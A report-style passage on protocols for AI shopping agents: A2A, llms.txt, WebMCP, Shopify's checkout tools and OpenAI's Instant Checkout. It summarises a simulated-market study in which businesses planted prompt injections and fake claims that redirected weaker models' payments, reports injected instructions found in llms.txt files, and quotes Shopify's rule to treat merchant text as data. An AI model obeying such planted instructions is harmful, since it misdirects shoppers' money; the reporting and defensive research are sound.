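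The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes signed cards as providing "cryptographic identity verification". That overstates what a signature alone provides. Ghumare is more careful, writing that a signature protects the card's integrity, but that the caller must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Signatures are also optional and protect only callers whose software checks them.

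### Support and actual use

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as the other founding members. In August 2025, IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, was released in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also oversees MCP.

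The usual measure of A2A's success is its number of supporters. The Linux Foundation reported on 9 April 2026 that support had grown from more than 50 organisations to over 150 in a year. A week later, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) put the number of technology companies at "over 100". A blog post, *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, dates the figure of more than 150 to July 2025. If that is right, most of the growth came in the first few months. The count is weak evidence of use, because a company can support a standard without running agents that follow it.

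There is less evidence of production use. The Linux Foundation's announcement lists supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations but doesn't name a company that uses A2A in any of them. Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms can host A2A agents, so the protocol is easy to obtain.

By August the Agentic AI Foundation had two more specific cases, both on phones. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its HarmonyOS system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is integrating with the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so that people can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call. The foundation says the WeChat connection uses "dual authorization" but doesn't explain who gives the two approvals.

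The foundation gives no number of users or completed tasks for either case, but both are named products with a described function, so they are better evidence than a list of supporters. Neither involves a shop. The foundation also reports that Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A to agents that shop and sell, but it doesn't name a retailer.

### A simulated market of agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market to test how customers might fare if agents bought on their behalf and other agents sold on behalf of businesses. They wrote their own protocol, with actions for searching, sending messages, proposing an order, paying and fetching replies. As in A2A, the agents had to learn about each other through messages.

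The researchers invented Mexican restaurants and contractors, and ran markets with 33 customers and 99 businesses or with 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items at a low price, plus one or two extras such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored a purchase with the formula

U = V × F − P

where *V* is what the customer's need is worth in dollars, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If suitable kettles cost $40 on average, *V* would be $80. The $44 kettle with $7 delivery would score 80 − 51 = 29, while a $28 kettle that arrived too late would score −28. The sum of all the scores is the customers' welfare.

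The agents were good at getting information from businesses once they had found the right ones. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Results were worse when agents had to write their own searches, but the commercial models still did better than a rule of buying the cheapest matching items without checking the extras.

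Longer lists of search results led the models to make worse choices. In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may explain part of its drop. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

#### The first offer usually won

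All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and the third offer only rarely. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but in their own results for contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. The order of the search results affected the leading models' choices much less.

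An agent that accepts the first offer it receives harms the customer only if a better offer arrives after it has paid. A shop that offers a kettle for $44 within a second could win the sale over one that takes five seconds to offer the same kettle for $36, and shops would then gain more from replying faster than from lowering prices. A developer could reduce the problem by having the software collect several offers before the model sees any of them.

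#### False claims and hidden instructions

The researchers also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or invented thousands of happy customers, and some warned of food poisoning at competitors. Others used prompt injection, disguising text as a system instruction to choose that business.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though Gemini was sometimes vulnerable to the strongest injection. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and false claims of popularity also won extra payments from the two small models.

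All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The market was also simpler than a real one, because no agent learned from earlier purchases and no business built up a reputation. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents assist people with high-stakes purchases and leave the decision to them. The manipulative text was in the businesses' descriptions. An Agent Card also has a description field, so a dishonest shop could put the same text there and still sign the card correctly.

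## llms.txt: site summaries written for language models

A shop can publish a text file instead of running an MCP server or its own agent. In September 2024 Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research lab Answer.AI, proposed that websites add a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site and links to its most useful pages.

Most websites are too long to fit into a model's input, so someone has to choose which pages the model reads. Howard (2024), in */llms.txt*, argued that a site's authors are best placed to choose. The file is in Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and links in plain text. Howard chose it because language models read it easily, and he fixed the order of the parts so that ordinary programs can read it too. An invented file for the kettle shop might look like this:

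```markdown
# Kettle Corner

> Online shop for kettles and toasters. Delivers in the United States.

Prices are in US dollars and do not include delivery.

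## Products

- [Kettles](/kettles.md): All models, with prices and sizes
- [Toasters](/toasters.md): All models, with prices

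## Policies

- [Delivery](/delivery.md): Costs and order deadlines
- [Returns](/returns.md)

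## Optional

- [Company history](/about.md)
```

The format requires only the title on the first line. The line that starts with ">" is the summary, and the owner can add background below it. The remaining headings introduce lists of links, and each link can have a note after a colon. The links here end in ".md" because Howard also proposed that sites publish Markdown copies of their pages, without the menus, adverts and scripts.

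An agent looking for the kettle could read this file, open two short texts, the kettle list and the delivery page, and learn that the steel model costs $44 and express delivery costs $7. To place an order, it would still need the shop's website or a service such as an MCP server.

An llms.txt file doesn't control access to a site, although its name resembles robots.txt, the file sites use to ask crawlers to stay out of certain parts. According to specification.website's */llms.txt*, listing a page doesn't open it to crawlers, and leaving one out doesn't protect it. A sitemap lists all of a site's pages for search engines, while an llms.txt file is meant to be selective and can link to other websites.

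### The revision of August 2026

Howard published a second version, *The /llms.txt file, v2*, on 10 August 2026. The file's layout is the same, and most of the changes concern how agents find it. Under the first version, an agent had to guess that a site had a file at its top level. Now a page can include a link, labelled "describedby" and not displayed by browsers, to the llms.txt file that covers it. A second label, "alternate", marks a link to the page's own Markdown copy. An agent that reached the $44 kettle from a web search could follow these links to the delivery terms.

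The new version also specifies that a file in a subfolder covers the pages in that folder, and that an agent should use the most specific file when several apply. This helps authors who control only one folder on a shared site, as many software projects do.

The first version of the proposal came with a tool that pasted the linked pages into one long text for a model. If the text had to be shorter, the tool left out the pages linked under "Optional". According to *Changes* (2026), the proposal no longer includes the tool. Agents should instead read or search the file and open only the pages they need, and "Optional" is now just a customary heading for less important links.

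*Changes* also reports that coding agents, which write software and look up documentation as they work, use the files "reliably", but it gives no figures. The available traffic data show very few readers of any kind.

### Who requests the files

The largest study of that traffic comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for search engine optimisation (SEO), which helps websites appear higher in search results. In *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, Linehan (2026) examined 137,210 domains that use Ahrefs' traffic analytics and had visitors in May 2026. About 38,000 of them (28%) had an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests that month.

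The other 3%, about 1,100 files, received roughly 22,000 requests. Named AI tools made 19.5% of these, which works out at about four a month for each file that had any visitors:

| Type of AI tool | Share of all requests |
|---|---|
| Agents, and crawlers that serve agents | 10.5% |
| Crawlers that collect training data | 5.3% |
| Assistants opening a page for a user | 2.5% |
| AI search bots | 1.1% |

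Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made more requests than any AI search bot. SEO auditing tools made 21.7% of all requests, and nearly half of those came from Ahrefs' own crawlers. Another 12% came from programs that check, catalogue or study llms.txt files and similar features.

Linehan treats the 28% as an upper limit, because Ahrefs' customers know more about SEO than most site owners. She also warns that a request shows only that a program fetched the file, not that a model read it or followed its links. The study may undercount AI tools, since 14.9% of the requests came from programs she couldn't identify, some of which may have been agents.

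No AI bot in the study requested an llms.txt file that didn't exist. Linehan concludes that AI tools fetch the file only when a link, an index or a user points them to it. If so, a shop that publishes the file without linking to it is unlikely to gain anything. Her data predate the revision, however. The "describedby" link might help, but only if developers program their agents to look for it.

A smaller test by Semrush, another SEO company, covered two months of one site's logs. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) reports that the test found no visits from GPTBot, ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot or Google-Extended. Google-Extended could not have appeared in the logs because, as Linehan explains, it is a label that site owners use in robots.txt, not a crawler.

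Many owners publish the file hoping that chatbots will mention their site more often. Codersera's *llms.txt Explained (May 2026)* (2026) describes a test of this by the SEO company SE Ranking, which used data on 300,000 domains to predict how often AI models cited a site. The predictions improved when the analysts removed the llms.txt data. That doesn't rule out a small effect, but it gives a shop no reason to expect more customers from the file.

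OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish llms.txt files for their own developer documentation. Redocly, whose documentation software generates these files for customers, notes that none of the AI labs has said its crawlers or products read llms.txt files on other sites.

### What the files contain

In July 2026, Common Crawl, which maintains a public archive of web pages, requested llms.txt and a longer variant, llms-full.txt, from millions of sites. It analysed the 584,107 files that contained text.

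Software had produced at least 68% of the llms.txt files that Common Crawl examined from a template. Wix, a website builder, accounted for 41% of all the files, and a few WordPress plugins accounted for most of the other templates that Common Crawl could trace. 1.4% of the files contained leftover text such as "[Insert company name]", evidently because some owners had asked a chatbot to write the file and hadn't checked the result.

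About half the files had the full structure in Howard's proposal, with a title, a summary and sections of links. Nearly 23% had no links. Search Engine Journal's *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds* notes that the proposal requires only a title, so these files follow its rules, but they can't direct an agent to any pages. Over 14,000 were GoDaddy notices for parked domains, which are web addresses without a working site. Files from the All in One SEO plugin had a median of 138 links and 8,772 tokens. The shopping agent described earlier, with its 26,000-token limit, would use about a third of that limit on such a file before opening a page about kettles.

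MCP appeared in 45% of the files, nearly always because Wix's template includes a line with the address of a service that agents can call. Common Crawl concludes that llms.txt is mainly used today by a site builder to direct agents away from its pages and towards a service. That is right by number of files, but it reflects one company's decision about its template rather than some 240,000 separate decisions by site owners, who may not know that the file exists. Common Crawl didn't test whether the services work or whether agents call them.

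Even Google seems to have published an llms.txt file by accident. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s llms.txt Guidance Depends On Which Product You Ask* reports that it appeared in December on the site where Google advises website owners about search. Google removed it within hours. Similar files stayed on its other developer sites, which suggested that its publishing software had added them automatically.

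Common Crawl found little prompt injection in llms.txt files, although a file written for agents is an obvious place for it. Its strictest search for hidden instructions matched ten files. Staff read all ten and judged four to be real injections, including one with instructions to act as a dog and fetch a second file. Technically skilled people had written all four deliberately, as a joke, a test or a demonstration. The other six were false alarms, such as pages explaining how language models work.

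Another 102 files, less than 0.02% of the total, contained sales instructions, such as to always recommend the company's product or never mention competitors. These matter more to shoppers than the jokes do. The search relied on lists of phrases, so it would have missed instructions in unusual wording.

### Why estimates of adoption differ

Published estimates of the share of sites with an llms.txt file range from under 0.005% to Linehan's 28%. SE Ranking found the file on about 10% of its domains in November 2025. Common Crawl received text from 11.72% of the llms.txt addresses it tried. It also cites two lower estimates, about 2% from the 2025 *Web Almanac* and under 0.005% from the SEO company Sistrix.

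Much of the range comes from which sites were sampled. Linehan studied the customers of an SEO company, while Common Crawl mainly used a random sample of sites its crawler had recently reached. Timing may matter too, because a single site builder or plugin can add the file to thousands of sites at once.

The measured adoption rate also depends heavily on what counts as a valid file. In Common Crawl's sample, 22.3% of the llms.txt addresses returned a successful response, but only about half of those responses contained plain text or Markdown. Many sites respond to any unknown address with an ordinary web page, and others had put a copy of robots.txt at the llms.txt address. Counting every successful response would have nearly doubled the reported rate. Linehan also excluded web pages and error messages, so her higher figure probably results more from her choice of sites than from how she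 tested the files.

Sistrix's estimate that under 0.005% of all websites have an llms.txt file is hard to reconcile with the others. Common Crawl alone collected more than half a million of these files, so there would have to be over 10 billion websites for the estimate to be right. Sistrix may have measured much earlier or counted websites differently.

### Google's two answers

In May 2026, two parts of Google gave site owners apparently contradictory advice. Google (2026) announced a guide to appearing in the AI features of its search engine. The guide's section on common misconceptions lists llms.txt among the things that owners can ignore, because Search doesn't use it.

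The same month, Google's Chrome team added a check for llms.txt to Lighthouse, a tool that tests web pages for technical problems. In the check's documentation, *llms.txt*, Google warns that without the file agents "may spend more time crawling the site" and recommends that site owners create one. But the check reports a problem only if the server fails when Lighthouse requests the file, and marks a missing file as "Not Applicable".

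John Mueller, who advises site owners for Google Search, explained that the two teams were addressing different uses. Linehan reports that Mueller said llms.txt is "not done for search" and called it a "temporary crutch" that might save coding tools some tokens when they read developer documentation. Mueller thought other sites needn't worry about it. In June, Google amended the search guide to say that the files neither help nor harm a site's ranking and that owners may keep them for other services, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026).

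This explanation resolves the contradiction and fits the traffic data fairly well, since Claude Code requested the files more often than AI search bots did. Mueller made a stronger claim in a Reddit discussion covered by Search Engine Journal, writing that no AI system uses llms.txt. That is hard to reconcile with his remark about coding tools.

He also asked why an agent couldn't write the file for itself if an owner can have a language model write it. It could, but then every visiting agent would have to read through the site, while the owner only has to do the work once. The owner can also add facts that the pages leave out. Mueller prefers WebMCP because it lets an agent already on a site complete a particular task, such as finding a product's final price with all fees and discounts.

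### When the file and the site disagree

Common Crawl found 32 llms.txt files that appeared to deny access to its crawler, CCBot. On 17 August 2026 it compared them with the same sites' robots.txt files, which CCBot obeys. It could check 31 of the sites, and none blocked the crawler. Fifteen had no restrictions on it, eleven excluded only a few paths, and five explicitly allowed it.

One of the 32 files, on proform.com, lists CCBot as blocked under a heading for the status of robots.txt "as of June 2026". The site's robots.txt doesn't mention CCBot and lets all crawlers in. Common Crawl calls this drift, meaning that the description no longer matches what it describes. But a single comparison can't show that the two ever matched. Some site owners may have believed that writing "blocked" in llms.txt was enough to block a crawler.

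The check compared two files for machines, but llms.txt could also disagree with the pages that customers see. Suppose the kettle shop raises express delivery from $7 to $9 and updates its delivery page but not llms.txt. Customers on the website see the new price, and someone will probably complain if it's wrong. An agent that relies on the summary in llms.txt would still tell its user that the kettle costs $51 with delivery, and the user might discover the extra $2 only at checkout or on the receipt.

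specification.website warns that an outdated file is worse than none. It generates its own llms.txt from the same content as its web pages, which makes this kind of error less likely. A shop could do the same, or leave prices and delivery dates out of the summary and link to pages that draw them from its database. The carefully chosen, handwritten summary that Howard had in mind is harder to keep accurate, because someone has to remember to update it.

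A person who suspects a mistake can open llms.txt in a browser, since it is plain text at a public address. But they would first need to know that their agent had relied on the file, and neither version of the proposal calls for agents to tell their users.

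## WebMCP: tools inside a page that a person also sees

An llms.txt file is separate from the pages that customers see, so the two can be inconsistent. WebMCP, a proposed browser feature, lets the page itself offer tools to an agent. A shop's page already contains JavaScript functions that filter a list of kettles or update the basket. With WebMCP, the page registers some of these functions with the browser as tools, and an agent working in the browser can call them while the page is open. A shop can also turn a form into a tool by adding labels to its HTML.

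An MCP server runs on the shop's computers, and an agent can call it without opening a page, whereas WebMCP tools disappear when the page closes. WebMCP tools also run in the person's own session, so if the person has already logged in, an agent can use their basket and account. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group traces the idea partly to this convenience. Alex Nahas, an engineer at Amazon, built a forerunner after finding that few of the company's internal services supported MCP's login method, even though users had already signed in to them through their browsers.

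Despite its name, WebMCP doesn't use MCP's messages. It borrows only MCP's format for describing a tool, and the browser handles the communication.

### Adding the kettle to the basket

The code below is invented, but it registers a tool in the way that Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, describe for Chrome:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "add_to_basket",
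  title: "Add to basket",
  description: "Add a product to the basket. Does not place an order.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      sku: {type: "string"},
      quantity: {type: "integer"}
    },
    required: ["sku", "quantity"]
  },
  annotations: {readOnlyHint: false},
  execute: async ({sku, quantity}) => {
    const basket = await addToBasket(sku, quantity);
    showBasket(basket);
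    return {items: basket.items, total: basket.total};
  }
});
```

Older guides use "navigator.modelContext" in the first line. According to *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026), the feature moved to "document.modelContext" in 2026, and Chrome 150 deprecated the old name.

The name, description and input schema work as they do in MCP. The "readOnlyHint" is false because the tool changes the basket. The "execute" function runs when an agent calls the tool, and here it uses two functions the shop already has, addToBasket and showBasket.

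Suppose the person has the shop's page open and has asked the browser's agent for the kettle. The purchase then moves forward like this:

1. The page loads and registers the tool with the browser.
2. The agent gets the page's list of tools and adds their descriptions to the model's input.
3. The model chooses "add_to_basket" and supplies the stock code K44 and a quantity of 1.
4. The browser runs the "execute" function in the page, which sends the shop's server the same request as the "Add to basket" button.
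5. The basket panel opens on the screen with the steel kettle in it, and the agent receives the contents and the $44 total.

The person sees the change only because the developer included showBasket. *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (neilosman-com.pages.dev, 2026) points out that the addToCart example in WebMCP's own documentation sends its request straight to the server without updating the page. Someone watching that page might still see an empty basket after the agent had filled it.

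A developer can turn a form into a tool by adding the attributes "toolname" and "tooldescription", and the browser works out the tool's inputs from the form's fields. Klepper and Beaufort explain that when an agent calls the tool, the browser moves to the form and fills it in where the person can see it. If the developer also adds "toolautosubmit", the browser can submit the form without waiting for the person to press the button.

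Google recommends limiting a tool's description to 500 characters and its output to 1,500, according to InfoQ (2026). The output limit is enough to list perhaps a dozen kettles with prices and delivery dates.

### What keeps a person present

In May 2026, Google said that WebMCP needs an open browser tab or a webview (a browser window inside another app). It ruled out "headless" use, in which software runs a browser without displaying anything. In the October version of its documentation, Google still lists headless browsing as a limitation but says it may be possible.

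The tab has to be open because the tools are part of the page's code. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer and one of WebMCP's editors, has suggested supporting background operations with service workers, which are scripts that a browser can run without an open page. An agent could then change the basket without the shop's page being open.

An open tab also doesn't prove that anyone is looking at it. *WebMCP*, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, presents "shared context and user control" as a design aim. But according to W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public record of one of the proposal's reviews, Farolino told reviewers in August that WebMCP can't verify whether a human is driving the browser. He called that a decision for each product. Human presence is therefore a design principle that browser and agent makers can abandon without breaking any technical rule.

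The draft also includes a function that lets a tool pause and ask the person a question, such as whether to accept a $51 total. In the April 2026 version, the browser instructions for this function read only "TODO: fill this out". Even in a finished version, the shop's developer would decide whether to use it.

Browsers do limit which documents may offer tools. A shop's page often contains frames from other companies, such as adverts or payment forms. Chrome's permissions policy for tools restricts frames from other sites by default, according to *What Is WebMCP?*. The DropTimes' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support* reports that Chrome also restricts the feature to origin-isolated documents, which it keeps separate from other sites. These protections don't depend on a person watching, so they would still make sense if browsers allowed headless use.

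The policy treats an outside company's script, such as a chat widget, the same as the shop's own code if the shop loads it directly into the page. W3C (2026) included protecting tools from such scripts on its April agenda.

The policy also doesn't trigger a permission prompt. Browsers show one before a site can use the camera, but the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group found no equivalent for tools and no sign on the screen that a page offers any. The group's notes are critical and don't represent a W3C consensus, but W3C's own architecture reviewers raised a similar concern in October that people might not know which tools a page has unless they ask the agent.

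### Shopify's checkout tools

Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other businesses, offers the clearest example of a purchase through WebMCP. In August 2026 it added tools to every shop built with Liquid, its template system, and merchants didn't have to install anything (*WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts*, 2026). The tools let an agent search the catalogue, manage the cart and take the shopper to the checkout page, but not complete the checkout.

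Shopify has since added tools to the checkout page. Shopify's *Web MCP tools* lists every tool an agent would need for the kettle. It could find the steel model with "search_catalog", display it with "show_variant" and put it in the cart with "create_cart". After "proceed_to_checkout" moves the tab to the checkout page, the agent has to fetch a new list of tools. It can then enter the address and choose express delivery with "update_checkout", and the person sees the total on the page change to $51.

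The last tool, "complete_checkout", places the order "after the buyer confirms it". It is unclear from that description whether the checkout page itself waits for the buyer's click or Shopify relies on the agent to ask. A careless agent could skip the confirmation in the second case but not in the first.

The design also allows for the shopper and the agent using the same page. If the shopper removes something from the cart after the agent last read it, the agent's next "update_cart" call changes nothing and returns the current contents, so the agent can't accidentally put back a kettle the shopper has just taken out. The buyer completes any Shop Pay (Shopify's payment service) login or payment challenge on the page, and the agent then reads the checkout again. Checkout has no tool for cancelling. Some purchases have no checkout tools at all, including business-to-business orders and orders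 that contain another shop's goods.

Agents must sign the browser's requests with Web Bot Auth, which lets a site verify who runs an automated visitor. Shopify also warns agents to treat text from merchants as data, not instructions, because it may contain prompt injection.

However, Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* recommends the company's MCP version to most developers because it works wherever the agent runs, and suggests WebMCP only for agents already operating in the buyer's browser. The buyer can still take part in an MCP checkout, since the standard flow ends with a link to the shop's own checkout page. But Shopify also lets eligible agents complete a purchase directly, in which case the buyer may never see that page.

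### Status and reviews

The draft's editors are Brandon Walderman of Microsoft and Khushal Sagar and Dominic Farolino of Google. They develop it in a Community Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's standards. Anyone can join such a group. The draft carries a notice that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one, although W3C members have discussed moving the work into a formal working group.

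In June 2026, Google announced an *origin trial* for WebMCP. Origin trials let websites use an experimental feature with real visitors for a limited time. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, plans to run the trial from version 149 to 156 and estimates that WebMCP will ship in version 157. According to Tiwari, Microsoft's Edge browser supports WebMCP only if users turn on a setting. The browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app also supports it.

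Apple opposes the proposal. On 11 June the team behind WebKit, the engine in its Safari browser, objected that an agent acts as a kind of assistive technology, like a screen reader, and should use a site the way its user would. According to *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026), the team proposes better HTML and accessibility labels, which would help both people and agents.

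The position of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is less clear. One of its reviewers proposed a neutral position in June. By August, Farolino was saying that Mozilla supported the JavaScript version, and in October he wrote that the editors were changing the design to gain its support. Farolino wants the proposal to succeed, and Mozilla hadn't yet published its updated position.

In the summer, the Community Group asked for W3C reviews of architecture, privacy and security. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records that by 20 August the privacy reviewers hadn't officially responded and the security reviewers had drafted an analysis of possible attacks. Reviews of accessibility and language support were to follow. In September, members of the architecture group noted that the chair of W3C's privacy group had filed an issue about privacy and security problems that the draft didn't mitigate.

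The review by W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) has been the most contentious. One reviewer, Marcos Cáceres, who also contributed to WebKit's position, said WebMCP might have the largest effect on web architecture he had seen. Another, Christian Liebel, liked the proposal. In interim comments published on 26 October, the TAG acknowledged that agents can be slow and unreliable on ordinary pages and that tools address this. It also listed concerns that "ought to be addressed before WebMCP ships", but its members hadn't agreed on how serious each one was. The TAG planned to consider Mozilla's new position before giving a verdict.

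### False descriptions and personal data

A page can describe a tool falsely. The shop's "add_to_basket" tool could also add the extended warranty, or a tool marked as read-only could subscribe the person to a newsletter. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the WebKit team's point that the specification itself offers "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior."

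Farolino replies that agents face the same dangers on pages without WebMCP, so the protection has to come from the agent or the browser. He has a point, since a button labelled "Add to basket" could also add a warranty. But an agent may be more likely to call a tool without asking if the page has marked it as read-only. The browser-operating program agent-browser therefore applies its own confirmation rules regardless of such hints. This is sensible because it doesn't depend on the hints being true, but it doesn't reveal a false description. A shopper who sees the basket can spot the warranty before paying, but the newsletter subscription might not appear on the page.

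The agent may also pass on more personal data than a form would collect. Suppose the shop's search tool has optional inputs for the buyer's budget and reason for buying. An agent that has read the buyer's messages could fill in both. The shop would learn that the buyer can spend $50 and needs a present by Friday, which few people would type into a search box.

Chromium's developers answer that agents should share sensitive information only with the consent of the user supervising them. Farolino adds that a careless agent can already type a Social Security number into a pizza shop's form, and that no web feature could stop an agent from copying personal details out of the user's email. Matthew Atkinson, a TAG reviewer, accepts part of this argument but replies that a new web platform feature should improve on the current situation.

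The editors are right that WebMCP can't solve the problem alone, but their comparison with forms leaves out a difference in what people can see. When an agent fills in a form, the data appears in fields on the page, where someone watching could notice it. The inputs to a JavaScript tool go directly to the page's code, and the person sees them only if the browser or the agent displays them.

### A second interface to maintain

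Chromium acknowledges that site owners may have to duplicate functions they have already built for people. The editors hope that most tools will be "thin wrappers", a few lines around existing code, like the kettle tool above. For simple forms, owners would only have to add labels. PPC Land reports that Google expects very complex sites to need more work, because their code has to keep the page and the tools in sync.

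A platform can spare merchants the work of writing tools, as Shopify did by writing them for all its Liquid shops. The cart tools call the same functions as other apps do, so a change to those functions affects both. An independent shop has to write and test its own tools, and update a tool's description when the shop's delivery terms change.

WebKit's alternative of improving the page itself would avoid the duplication. But Farolino argues that many tasks, such as filtering products on a page or adding an overlay in a picture editor, don't fit into a form. Yoav Weiss, who works on WebMCP for Shopify's shops, adds the example of searching a store's policies and doubts that HTML could define an element for every such task in advance. Farolino reported in August that developers had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times during the trial, compared with about 20,000 times for forms.

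Those totals are weaker evidence of what developers prefer than they seem. A page registers its tools each time it loads, so a single busy platform could account for most of the 172 million. The totals also don't show that the tools needed JavaScript. Cáceres described a demonstration in which the developer wrote limits on a value into the tool's instructions, although HTML already has "min" and "max" attributes for this.

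Some TAG members are also concerned that WebMCP removes site owners' incentive to make their pages accessible. If the "Add to basket" button doesn't work with a keyboard, an agent that calls the tool will still succeed, and the owner may never learn of the fault. Yet agents could greatly help some disabled people. *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* mentions Léonie Watson, who chairs the W3C's board and uses a screen reader. She has described an assistant that lets her search for clothes, ask about them and fill her basket by voice, which is almost the only way she has been able to shop for clothes independently.

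The same article proposes requiring every JavaScript tool to correspond to a real control on the page that assistive technology can reach. A browser could check that the kettle page has such a button, but not that the button is well labelled or easy to use.

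## Instant Checkout: OpenAI's attempt to move the purchase into ChatGPT

With Shopify's WebMCP tools, the shopper still ends up on the shop's own checkout page. Instant Checkout replaced that page with a few screens inside ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it on 29 September 2025 with the payments company Stripe and gave it up less than six months later.

OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced that ChatGPT users in the United States could buy from American sellers on Etsy, an online marketplace, and that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow soon. Kahn (2025) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* that ChatGPT had previously recommended products and linked to the merchants' websites. Now users could tap a "Buy" button on some products and confirm the order, delivery details and payment without leaving the chat. Each order could contain only one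 item, though OpenAI planned to add multi-item baskets.

Merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said that the fee did not influence ChatGPT's recommendations and that products available through Instant Checkout got no preference. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout, so a participating shop could appear above a rival that had not joined.

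### Buying the kettle through the protocol

Instant Checkout ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard by OpenAI and Stripe that turns a checkout into a series of messages between an agent and a shop. A shop can handle these messages through an ordinary web API or through MCP, and it decides which agents to accept. The protocol had no directory of shops. According to its official site, each AI platform admits shops itself, so a shop that wanted to sell in ChatGPT had to apply to OpenAI.

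The shop first supplies a product feed, a regularly updated data file. Worldline's *Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP)* lists product codes, descriptions, prices, stock and images among the feed's contents. The shop sets the price and knows the real stock level, while ChatGPT has a copy that may be out of date. The feed is enough for ChatGPT to recommend the steel kettle at $44, but the shop can't work out the tax until it has an address.

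When the person taps "Buy", ChatGPT asks the shop to create a *checkout session*, the record of one purchase in progress. The request contains the kettle's code, the quantity, and the buyer's name, email and address. The shop replies with the current price and the delivery options. If the person picks express delivery, ChatGPT sends an update and the shop recalculates the total. This invented reply follows the format in Stripe's *Build the Agentic Commerce Protocol checkout endpoints*, with amounts in cents and a made-up tax:

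```json
{
  "id": "checkout_k44",
  "status": "ready_for_payment",
  "currency": "usd",
  "line_items": [{
    "id": "K44",
    "item": {"id": "K44", "quantity": 1},
    "base_amount": 4400, "discount": 0,
    "subtotal": 4400, "tax": 352, "total": 4752
  }],
  "fulfillment_options": [
    {"type": "shipping", "id": "standard", "title": "Arrives Monday",
     "subtotal": 0, "tax": 0, "total": 0},
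    {"type": "shipping", "id": "express", "title": "Arrives Thursday",
     "subtotal": 700, "tax": 0, "total": 700}
  ],
  "fulfillment_option_id": "express",
  "totals": [
    {"type": "subtotal", "display_text": "Subtotal", "amount": 4400},
    {"type": "fulfillment", "display_text": "Shipping", "amount": 700},
    {"type": "tax", "display_text": "Tax", "amount": 352},
    {"type": "total", "display_text": "Total", "amount": 5452}
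  ],
  "messages": [],
  "links": []
}
```

The shop must return the full state of the order every time, so ChatGPT never has to calculate a total. Here the total is $54.52. It includes tax, so it is further over the $50 limit than the $51 in the earlier examples. The person sees this total before paying and can still cancel.

The buyer's card is saved in ChatGPT, and the shop never receives the number. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI sends the payment details to the shop's payment provider with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The provider returns a *payment token*, a substitute for the card number that works only within those limits. The token can be used only once, and Stripe's version is tied to one merchant and one total, so the kettle shop couldn't use it to charge for a warranty later. OpenAI also attaches a unique key to the request so that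 the provider can recognise it if OpenAI resends it after a failed connection.

ChatGPT then sends the token to the shop and asks it to complete the session. The shop can still decline the order, for example if the last kettle has just sold. If it accepts, it charges the token through its provider, creates the order in its own system and returns a confirmation with a link to the order. The shop is the *merchant of record*, the seller responsible for the transaction. It passes the sales tax on to the authorities and handles delivery, returns and refunds.

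The shop therefore has a record of the customer's name, address and order, much as it would after a sale on its website. OpenAI said it shared only what the order required. The order wouldn't show the shop that the person had also considered the $28 kettle, which it might have noticed if they had browsed its pages.

### Few shops and few purchases

Few of the million merchants OpenAI had promised for Instant Checkout went live. *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, by the research company Forrester, cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that only a dozen Shopify merchants were live when OpenAI changed course in early March 2026. A month earlier, Shopify had told Forrester that the number was closer to 30.

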